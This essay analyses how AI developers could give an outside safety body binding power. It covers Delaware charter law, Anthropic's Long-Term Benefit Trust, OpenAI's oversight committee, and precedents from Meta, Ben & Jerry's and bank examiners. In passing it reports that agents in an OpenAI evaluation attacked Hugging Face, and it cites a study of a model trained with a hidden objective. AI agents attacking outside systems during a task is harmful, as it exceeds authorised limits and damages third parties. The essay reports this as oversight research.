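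*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery ruling on January 20, 2026. The court found that the pension fund had waited too long to sue. The Chancery judge had treated the consent rights as *void*, which meant they could be challenged at any time. The Supreme Court called them at most *voidable*, because the company could have lawfully granted the same rights by another route. The time to sue therefore ran from 2014, when the company signed and disclosed the agreement, and the court used a three-year limit as its guide. According to Governance Intelligence, the court expressly declined to decide whether the terms violated section 141(a).

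That leaves some doubt about a contract with a council that owns no shares. The Chancery court had distinguished ordinary commercial contracts, which often restrict a company, from arrangements about who governs it. A promise to let an evaluator test each model looks commercial, but a general veto over what an AI company may run looks a lot like governance. Section 122(18) covers only contracts with stockholders, so the company could fix this by selling the council one share before signing.

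Section 141(a) allows the certificate to assign the board's powers to whatever "person or persons" it names, and they need not own shares. But stockholders must vote on the change, and the public can read it.

| Where the developer writes the power | What it can cede | Who can receive it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Most board decisions | Anyone the certificate names | The board and stockholders, by whatever vote the certificate requires |
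| Stockholder agreement under section 122(18) | A veto, or a promise to act or refrain | Anyone, if a current or prospective stockholder signs | The parties to the agreement |
| Special class of shares | Election of directors, and votes on listed matters | Whoever holds the shares | The board and stockholders, usually with the holder's consent |
| Commercial contract | Specific promises; a broad veto is open to challenge | Anyone | The parties to the contract |

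A breach of the certificate also has different consequences from a breach of contract. Courts can treat a corporate act that violates the certificate as void. This works well when the act is issuing shares or electing a director, but less well when it is releasing a model, because declaring the release invalid doesn't bring back published weights. The council would still need an injunction before the release.

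### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has used a special class of shares. It is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, however, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

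The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to defend the purpose. It has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of one appointment. In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

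The trust holds a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. It carries no right to dividends and no vote on other stockholder matters.

The seven co-founders hold the other special share, Class F, through a jointly owned company. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything stockholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class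 T has no expiry date, so on paper the trust will outlast the founders.

It is less clear how firm the trust's majority is. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) gives the trust four of seven directors. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three on its own, and that appointing or removing the seventh director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from the stock exchange's independence rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. If Head Topics is right, the trust can get the fourth seat it needs for a majority only with the cooperation of a committee that includes a founder.

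Stockholders may also be able to change the trust over the trustees' objections. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's lawyers described the ways to amend it, including one that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders do so without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized this arrangement, arguing that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked and had not published the details. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

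An override of this sort is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors could drift or fall under someone's influence, and the company would otherwise have no way to correct them. The problem is that founders and employees hold this one, and they are the people an outside body would most need to restrain if the company's own judgement went wrong. The company and its larger stockholders, who have the right to enforce the trust's terms, are also insiders.

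### From electing directors to stopping a release

If Anthropic's trustees learned of a model launch three days beforehand and thought it reckless, they would have no vote on it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive either. Bilanz describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only indirectly.

The trustees can ask the directors they elected to stop the launch. Those directors owe their duties to the company, so they must use their own judgement and can't simply follow the trust's instructions. Suppose the trustees elected four of the seven directors, each of the four has an 80% chance of agreeing with them, and the other three directors back the launch. A halt needs all four votes. If the four decide independently, the chance of a halt is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

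If the vote fails, the trustees can remove the directors who disagreed and elect others. The threat of removal may well change a director's mind. But the trustees have only until Thursday to find qualified people willing to join the board of a company worth over a trillion dollars during a dispute. The new directors must then meet and vote. They must also get the staff to obey them, which OpenAI's directors could not do in November 2023.

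A vacant board seat can matter as much as a hostile director. Anthropic's trust had the right to choose a majority of the company's directors, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, after a director resigned in May. For those five months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the stockholders. The chief executive could generally break a tie under the certificate then in force.

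The trust cannot itself delay, veto or stop a release, but it can influence who holds those powers. This indirect influence suits slow questions, such as whether the company has drifted from its purpose over two years. Directors chosen by the trust could also block a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation, because Delaware law requires directors to approve either one before stockholders vote on it.

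Anthropic could give the trust control over releases with a fairly short amendment. Delaware lets a company attach almost any vote to a special share, so Class T could carry the right to approve the launch of any model above a stated level of capability. The certificate already takes a small step in that direction. According to loops, it entitles the trust to advance notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees time to make those telephone calls. It is unclear whether four part-time trustees could judge a launch, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

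### OpenAI's memorandum with California

OpenAI took the opposite route. It began as a charity and had to bargain with the state for permission to become more like an ordinary company. In October 2025 its commercial business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the corporation and held a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

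Attorneys general supervise charities, so those of California and Delaware could have gone to court to block the change. California agreed not to object on the terms set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed on October 27. The six-page memorandum contains the closest thing to the example pledge that any large developer has agreed to.

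The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board holds the power. The memorandum confirms the committee's authority to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Section 122(18) supports such a contract because the Foundation is a stockholder.

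When OpenAI's board decides safety and security issues, it must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. An ordinary public benefit corporation's board would balance the two. The duty is in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, so a future board can't drop it by passing a resolution.

The scope of the committee's authority is less clear. "Halting the release" would not obviously cover an experiment inside the company, such as the evaluation whose agents attacked Hugging Face. The approval right seems wider, because the committee's remit covers "model development and deployment", and it extends to affiliates that the Foundation controls. If the committee relied on that wording to claim authority over an internal experiment, the company's lawyers would cite the narrower phrase in response. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that might settle the question.

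The Foundation's other rights come from its Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. (Anthropic uses the same letter for shares that have almost no votes.) While the Foundation keeps this stock, the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or its material assets, or issue other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board can decide to give up the stock.

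The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a serious cut to its Class N rights or a move out of California. The period starts only when the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto over these changes, so if the state objects, it must persuade OpenAI or find grounds to sue within that period.

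The memorandum offers even weaker protection against changes to the safety committee. The Foundation must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but there is no minimum notice period. It must send the text of amendments to the approval contract "promptly", which could mean after they are made. If an amendment removed the contract's main protections, the state would have a decent case that the contract no longer provides an "effective approval right" and so violates the memorandum.

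The memorandum sends any dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction OpenAI has accepted. This is useful because the extent of California's authority over a Delaware charity had been contested, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in a letter to the attorney general that May. The memorandum sets no fines or fixed damages, so a judge would have to decide the remedy for a breach. OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, because ending the memorandum requires the written consent of both parties.

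An incidental term of the memorandum requires OpenAI to publish its charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The charter includes OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it, so the company would have to answer to California if it quietly deleted that promise. The memorandum adds nothing about who decides when the promise applies.

### The first year

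The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the spring of 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its questions had held up others. He added that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. The testimony is the best evidence so far that a body of this kind can slow a launch. It can't show who would win a disagreement, because by Kolter's account there wasn't one.

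The coalition doubts the people who would oversee the company. The Foundation and the company had almost identical boards, and only Kolter sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The other Foundation directors would have to approve a launch as directors of the company and then judge, as directors of the charity, whether the company was acting properly. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. Under the theory of formal and real authority, a committee like that will usually let the developer's choice stand.

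The attack on Hugging Face is an example. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about this in time to disagree. OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

Delaware and California had both asked for more separation between the boards. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that within a year at least two directors, including Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at the company. He clearly satisfies Delaware's condition. California's version calls for a "current" director, and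 he was not one when the parties signed, but it would be odd to object on that ground because he is better qualified.

Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now do not sit on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which advocates published at the end of the first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. That seems fair given how few directors serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano could still have more influence than one vote in 11, because a director who understands the technology can tell the others what to ask.

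The states have also begun to use their powers. Delaware's Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California has sued over the same attack but made no claim under the memorandum, which no court has yet interpreted.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in federal court in August 2024 to enforce its charitable purpose. He argued that he had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the public. His main claims were unjust enrichment and *breach of charitable trust*, meaning that OpenAI and its leaders had misused assets given for a charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI denied making any such promise and called the suit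 an attempt to slow down a competitor to Musk's own AI company.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to freeze the restructuring while the case went on, because Musk had not shown he was likely to win. She later let the central claims go to trial. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust, or whether the restructuring violated it.

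A donor is an unusual plaintiff in such a case. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, partly because the charity might otherwise spend its money defending against their lawsuits. Enforcement is mainly the attorney general's job. California also lets a charity's directors sue, as well as people with a contractual or property interest in the gift, and the attorney general can authorise a private person to sue in the state's name. A donor who wants a secure right to enforce a condition should therefore write it into the gift. Musk had to build his case largely from emails and conversations.

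His suit was useful even though he lost, because Kolter had to testify at the trial and his account of the committee's two delays became public. The attorneys general used their authority to secure the restructuring agreements without a trial, and nobody could dismiss their intervention as a rival's grudge. But a pledge that relies on officials alone depends on their priorities and budgets, and both offices change hands at elections.

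Musk and the pension fund in the Moelis case lost for much the same reason. Each challenged an arrangement years after learning, or having the chance to learn, what was wrong with it. An AI developer's safety council may end up in the same position if it tolerates small breaches to keep good relations and then finds it has waited too long to object to a large one. A clause requiring the developer to certify each year that it has obeyed the council would help, because each false certificate would be a new breach with its own deadline for suing.

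### The example pledge as an article of the certificate

The example pledge could go into a Delaware certificate in roughly this form:

> "The company and its affiliates may not train, run, copy or transfer a model that the Safety Council has halted unless the council consents in writing. The company may not give any model's weights to anyone who has not agreed with the council to accept the same limits. No amendment, merger, conversion or dissolution may weaken this article without the council's consent and 90 days' notice to the attorney general. If the council can no longer function, a court may appoint new members."

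**Amendment.** Without the third sentence, the board and a simple majority of stockholders could repeal the article. A higher voting threshold gives less protection when insiders hold most of the votes. In a company with Anthropic's voting structure, the founders start with 50.1% of the votes, so they need about a third of the remaining votes to reach a two-thirds threshold and 80% of them to reach a 90% threshold. The founders would supply some of these themselves, since they also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly a tenth of the company, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

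Requiring the council's own consent is much stronger, because no number of shares can replace it. Delaware law also protects the voting threshold. If a certificate requires a larger vote than the statute does, only that larger vote can remove the requirement. Rigidity is a serious drawback, though, for rules about technology that changes every few months. The council can agree to sensible revisions, and the court can replace its members if the council has collapsed, but the court can't do so when the council is functioning and wrong. A developer might reasonably want an override for that case, such as 90% of the votes plus a judge's finding that the council has abandoned its purpose.

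**Sale of the company.** A buyer who acquires the developer's shares gets a company whose certificate still contains the article. A merger is more dangerous because the developer and its certificate may cease to exist. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998) that whether a class of stockholders can vote on a merger that eliminates its rights depends on the exact wording of the certificate. Drafters have since added language covering mergers, and OpenAI's memorandum protects the Foundation's shares from changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". The word "conversion" in the article covers a similar risk, since a Delaware company can become a Nevada company and adopt a new certificate.

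If the developer sells its weights instead of its shares, the buyer has its own certificate and no reason to obey another company's council. The article therefore requires the recipient to sign an agreement with the council before receiving the weights. A buyer who signs may still come to regret it, as the long dispute between Ben & Jerry's and its owner Unilever suggests.

Entrenchment is weakest in bankruptcy, which is a realistic possibility. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion of cash at Anthropic, far less than the company has committed to spend on computing. Federal bankruptcy law puts creditors first. A judge can approve a sale of assets free of others' claims to them, and a bankrupt company can reject many of its contracts, leaving the other side with a claim for damages. The council's damages would be close to nothing. Delaware law also allows a court-approved reorganisation to amend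 the certificate without the usual votes.

The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights in a separate company that borrows nothing and licenses them back. Banks use similar companies to shield assets from a parent's creditors. The separate company's certificate would contain the same article, and the company would need an independent director's vote to file for bankruptcy. Giving the council a veto over filing is riskier. In 2016, a Delaware bankruptcy judge refused to enforce a veto that a lender had obtained along with a single share, and a council with one share and no money at stake might look just as artificial. These measures don't guarantee that a judge will leave a very valuable model switched off while creditors go unpaid, so the council should have the right to be heard before any sale.

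**Transfer to an affiliate.** The developer could also move the model without changing the article. Suppose it copies the weights to a joint venture abroad in which it owns 49%. If "affiliate" means a company that the developer controls, the venture may not count as one, and it can run the halted model while the developer truthfully reports that it has stopped. Rules written for ordinary assets may not cover this kind of transfer. For example, OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval for a "sale of material assets", but handing over a copy of the weights is not a sale.

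The article therefore covers copying as well as transfer, and applies to "anyone" who receives the weights. That includes the cloud companies that host the models for customers, which already hold copies and would also have to sign. They might refuse or ask for a discount, so the developer would learn what the pledge costs before making it.

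## Whether the outside body can stay independent

The certificate article protects the Safety Council's powers but contains almost nothing about the council's members. A developer that can't take away the council's veto may still be able to pick friendly members, underfund the council, or wear down anyone who votes against a launch.

An outside body is *independent* if it can rule against the developer without losing its members, money or access as a result. This depends on who appoints the body, who pays it, who can dismiss its members, what it may see, and what it can do if the developer ignores it. Strength in one of these doesn't make up for weakness in another. Anthropic's trustees, for instance, have a large say in choosing their successors, but that would not help them object to a launch they didn't know about.

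AI developers have little history of giving outsiders binding power, but other companies have done it, and some of them later regretted it.

### Binding rulings on single posts

Facebook, now Meta, created its Oversight Board in 2020 to review decisions about what users may post. Facebook picked the first few members, who helped pick the next ones. Under the plan in Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the board would then take the lead in choosing its own members. A separate trust formally appoints and pays them. Under the board's charter, the trust can remove members for misconduct, but it can't remove them or withhold their pay because of their rulings. The company put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022).

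A 2023 case from Cambodia tested both the board's binding rulings on posts and its non-binding advice on policy. Meta had left up a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful speech about topics such as immigration and gender, and cut back automated enforcement. The Oversight Board had no vote on these changes. In April, it objected in its rulings on a group of cases that Meta had acted hastily and had not shown that it had studied the effects on human rights. Meta had to obey the rulings on the posts, but it only had to respond to the objection.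 The board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the board judges posts partly against Meta's own policies. Meta had therefore changed part of the standard that the board applies. An AI developer can do the same if its auditor checks it against the developer's own framework.

The board's advice has some effect. Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations it received between 2020 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, though Meta chose which ones. The board has had more trouble getting information. In October 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. *The Wall Street Journal* had described the system from leaked documents a month earlier.

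The board's dependence on Meta's money is the other weak point. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta agreed in May 2026 to fund the board through 2028. Meta had been considering ending the funding, according to a Platformer report that Social Media Today cited. The board's trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has paid, but it can decline to pay more. The board did not disclose the new amount. MediaPost put it at $13 million, less than half of the $30 million a year that Meta promised in 2024. Board members can overrule Meta on a single post without much fear, but they have a reason to avoid a fight that would persuade Meta not to renew the funding.

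A developer could remove that worry by paying in advance. A safety council that costs $20 million a year would need $200 million for ten years, about what Anthropic took in every 26 hours between July and September.

### Ways around a ban on dismissal

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's got stronger terms when Unilever bought it in 2000. The merger agreement, which co-founder Ben Cohen later filed in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), created an 11-member board on which Unilever directly chose only one director. Seven independent directors would name their own successors, and Unilever promised not to remove any of them unless a majority of the seven asked it to in writing. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. A majority could block new products, changes in product standards, marketing materials and uses of the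 trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not give the board, so it held the residual control rights.

Ben & Jerry's board seemed permanent. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, once said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The directors quoted him in a brief they filed jointly with the company's charitable foundation, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (*Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). By the directors' account, the board used its authority for two decades, for example to prevent the closure of a Vermont plant and to resist cheaper ingredients.

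In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Its parent company, Unilever, said at the time that it had always recognised the right of the Ben & Jerry's board to make decisions about the social mission. A year later Unilever sold the brand's rights in Israel and the occupied territories to a distributor that would keep selling there, and the board sued. A federal judge refused to block the arrangement, calling the harm "too speculative", according to CBS News' *Judge rejects Ben & Jerry's bid to block ice cream sales*. In a December 2022 settlement, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and make a series of charitable payments.

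The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied censoring anyone. On December 6, 2025, during the case, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within ten days Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for directors, including a nine-year term limit that counted time already served. By late January six of the eight directors had left, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The two who remained had links to the parent company and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

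Magnum argued that it had lawfully amended the bylaws and that the directors no longer qualified to serve. The directors answered that disqualifying them was the same as removing them, which the agreement forbade.

No court has settled that question. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth in Ben & Jerry's suit against Unilever. He found that the agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue, but wrote that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively", as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). He allowed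 the directors to challenge the new eligibility rules, however.

Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while its spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The founders have since explored moving Ben & Jerry's into employee ownership, but Magnum says the business is not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.

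The board thus had a veto over trademark deals but could not go to court in the company's name when the owner ignored it. The contract version of the example pledge avoids this problem because the council could sue in its own name. The council would also need legal funding that the developer can't cut off.

Magnum, in turn, accused Mittal in a September filing of abusive conduct, appointing friends to the board, and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers called this a campaign of intimidation, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. If the accusations are true, the rule that she could be removed only by fellow directors protected misconduct as well as independence. A safety council could let a judge or arbitrator remove a member for proven misconduct, so that the developer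 would never need that power.

A person protected from dismissal can also be pressured into resigning. When Rupert Murdoch bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* of London in 1981, the British government attached conditions to the sale. The conditions covered the papers' separate publication, the powers of independent directors, and editors' control over their journalists and over political comment, according to UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022). Murdoch could not dismiss an editor without the independent directors' approval. In March 1982 he asked Harold Evans, the editor of *The Times*, to resign. Evans refused at first but resigned within about a week. Some of his senior staff had also wanted him to go.

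Evans resigned, so Murdoch did not need the directors to approve a dismissal. In *Good Times, Bad Times* (1983), Evans wrote that Murdoch had broken his guarantees. That November a minister, Norman Tebbit, told Parliament that the promises on editorial independence were in the company's articles of association and that, as far as he knew, the company had complied with them (Hansard, 1983). The guarantee could keep an editor in his job only if he would keep working for an owner who wanted him out.

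The restrictions lasted in some form for 41 years. In 2019 Murdoch's company, News UK, persuaded the government to accept looser undertakings that let the two papers share resources. In February 2021 it asked to be released from those too, citing the decline of print newspapers. The editors and the independent directors supported the request, according to the UK government's *Invitation to Comment*. The culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, granted it in February 2022, saying she had received no objections to her plan to do so, according to InPublishing's *Ban on merger between The Times and The Sunday Times lifted*. The independent directors then left. News UK proposed replacing them with a committee of at least three people to monitor independence and mediate disputes, Press Gazette reported.

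Release may have been sensible for newspapers that were losing readers. But an official who consults only the owner and people who have worked with it for years is unlikely to hear the arguments against release. If an attorney general has to approve changes to a safety council, the developer's critics should also receive notice and a chance to object.

Drafters can block the methods that Magnum and Murdoch used. Each council member could serve a single six-year term under the eligibility rules in force when they were appointed. If a member left early for any reason, the council would choose the replacement, and the departing member could publicly explain why they left. A developer could still make the work unpleasant, but it would gain less from it.

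### Examiners who work inside the bank

A body can lose its independence even if the company it oversees does nothing hostile. Amodei's precedent for embedded AI evaluators is the examiners who work inside large American banks. These examiners have most of the protections and access an AI evaluator could want. They answer to a public agency, the bank can't dismiss them, and they can see almost everything.

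In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study how the bank had supervised Wall Street before the financial crisis. Beim's report described a culture of groupthink. Managers made decisions by consensus and sent findings through layers of vetting that weakened them, and examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, according to a ProPublica story carried by Common Dreams (2014). Some staff believed that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks". One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." *Regulatory capture* means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it regulates. PropertyCasualty360 (2014) reported that senior officers at the New York Fed asked Beim to remove the quotation and that he refused.

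Beim's evidence comes from interviews at one institution just after a disaster, when people look for someone to blame. Much of what he found also had more to do with the New York Fed's own hierarchy than with stationing examiners inside banks. An examiner with a serious worry had to get it past several managers who preferred agreement. Staff at an AI evaluator could have the same trouble if their leaders want to keep a good relationship with the developer.

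The report became public through a lawsuit by Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her in 2012 after about seven months. Segarra said she was fired for doing what Beim recommended, according to CU Times (2014). The Fed denied punishing her for her findings, and the courts dismissed her case without deciding whether she was right about Goldman.

Statistical research is more mixed. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, so the choice of examiner matters. But *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more regulators leave for private jobs when enforcement is tough, which is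 the opposite of what one would expect if banks mainly used jobs to reward leniency. Banks may instead want to hire people who understand strict rules.

Several reforms followed the crisis. In 2010 the Federal Reserve gave a committee led from Washington more control over the supervision of the largest firms, so local teams no longer made the final decisions. In 2014 it began a review of whether dissenting views reached its decision makers. Since 2004, federal law had made senior examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they had supervised, and in 2016 the Fed extended its restrictions to more staff. At a Senate hearing in November 2014, a senator still spoke of "troubling reports" that the New York Fed was back to business as usual (US Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570*). After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Fed's own review found that supervisors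 had identified problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. It is hard to tell from this whether the reforms reduced capture, but they did not make supervisors reliably forceful.

AI evaluators could still easily copy the Fed's reforms. An evaluator could replace part of its embedded team each year, have the team's findings reviewed by colleagues who never visit the developer, and send dissenting opinions to its own board. It could also bar staff from working for the developer for a year after they leave. Rotation has a drawback, though, because newcomers may need months to understand a developer's systems, and a team that is always learning is easy to mislead.

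### When the developer picks its evaluator

So far, developers have chosen their own evaluators, and the White House Accord lets them continue to. They may have chosen well, but this way of choosing is biased even if every evaluator is honest.

Suppose a model is unsafe, and each competent evaluator has a 20% chance of missing the flaw. If someone other than the developer assigns one evaluator, the model passes 20% of the time. If the developer can quietly try three and publish the most favourable result, the model fails only when all three find the flaw. Assuming their errors are independent, that happens about 51% of the time (0.8³), so the model passes 49% of the time. With five evaluators, it passes 67% of the time. The developer gains this advantage without anyone lying. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission, including those they abandon, would remove most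 of it.

Disclosure is less effective against the pressure that repeat business puts on evaluators. An evaluator that depends on a few developers for its income knows it may lose the next contract if it writes a harsh report, and developers can identify lenient evaluators from published reports without secretly trying any out.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much an auditor's independence matters. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.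 Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The researchers tested these changes as a package, so the result doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of particles in smoke than one of a model's alignment. Even so, this is about the best evidence available that auditors behave differently when the firms they inspect neither choose nor pay them.

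Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026. Its Advanced AI Framework would let the government block dangerous releases and would require the largest developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them within six months of the rules taking effect. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework also includes a rating and assignment system for evaluators, meant to prevent developers from picking the most lenient one, a practice known as "evaluator shopping". The ban on financial ties is hard to apply because a fee from the developer is itself a financial tie. A pool like the one in Gujarat would solve this if every large developer paid into it and an administrator paid the evaluators.

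A rating system would have to measure evaluators' skill, which is difficult when the disasters they look for are rare. One way is to plant a flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams at Anthropic and elsewhere to investigate it. Three teams identified the goal. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. A rating body could run such tests every year, but it would need to give all evaluators equal access, or the ratings would partly measure how much access developers had given them.

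Assignment also has a discouraging history in finance. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before 2008 the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a new board assign agencies to rate such securities. The final law instead required a study, followed by a rule if the securities regulator thought one was needed. No assignment system came into force. The rating agencies had lobbied against assignment. AI evaluation is still a small industry, so an assignment system would be easier to set up now than after evaluators have built businesses around choosing their clients.

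Assigning evaluators to developers works best when several evaluators could do the job about equally well. If only two groups can test a model for some danger, an outside administrator has little choice and may assign a poor evaluator where the developer would have picked a good one. A reasonable compromise is to have the developer choose one evaluator and the administrator choose another, and to let both evaluators publish their disagreements.

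### Evaluators that exist by invitation

Developers and some evaluators can reply that these standards are too demanding for a young field. Evaluators need access to unreleased models and internal records, and no American law requires developers to grant most of the access they want. An evaluator that insisted on the right to publish everything and refused any money or computing power from the developer might not get the access it needs to evaluate anything.

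Developers have also paid for some of the field's growth. In 2024 Anthropic offered to fund outsiders to build tests of advanced models, The Stack reported. It later launched a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* explains what the company regards as rigorous. Researchers who want a grant have a reason to study what Anthropic thinks is worth measuring, even if the guidance is sound. In his June proposals, Amodei called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure that they have funding and access, which would make evaluators less dependent on any one company.

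The reply is convincing about how evaluators get started. Evaluation by an outside group that the developer chose and can dismiss is clearly better than no outside evaluation.

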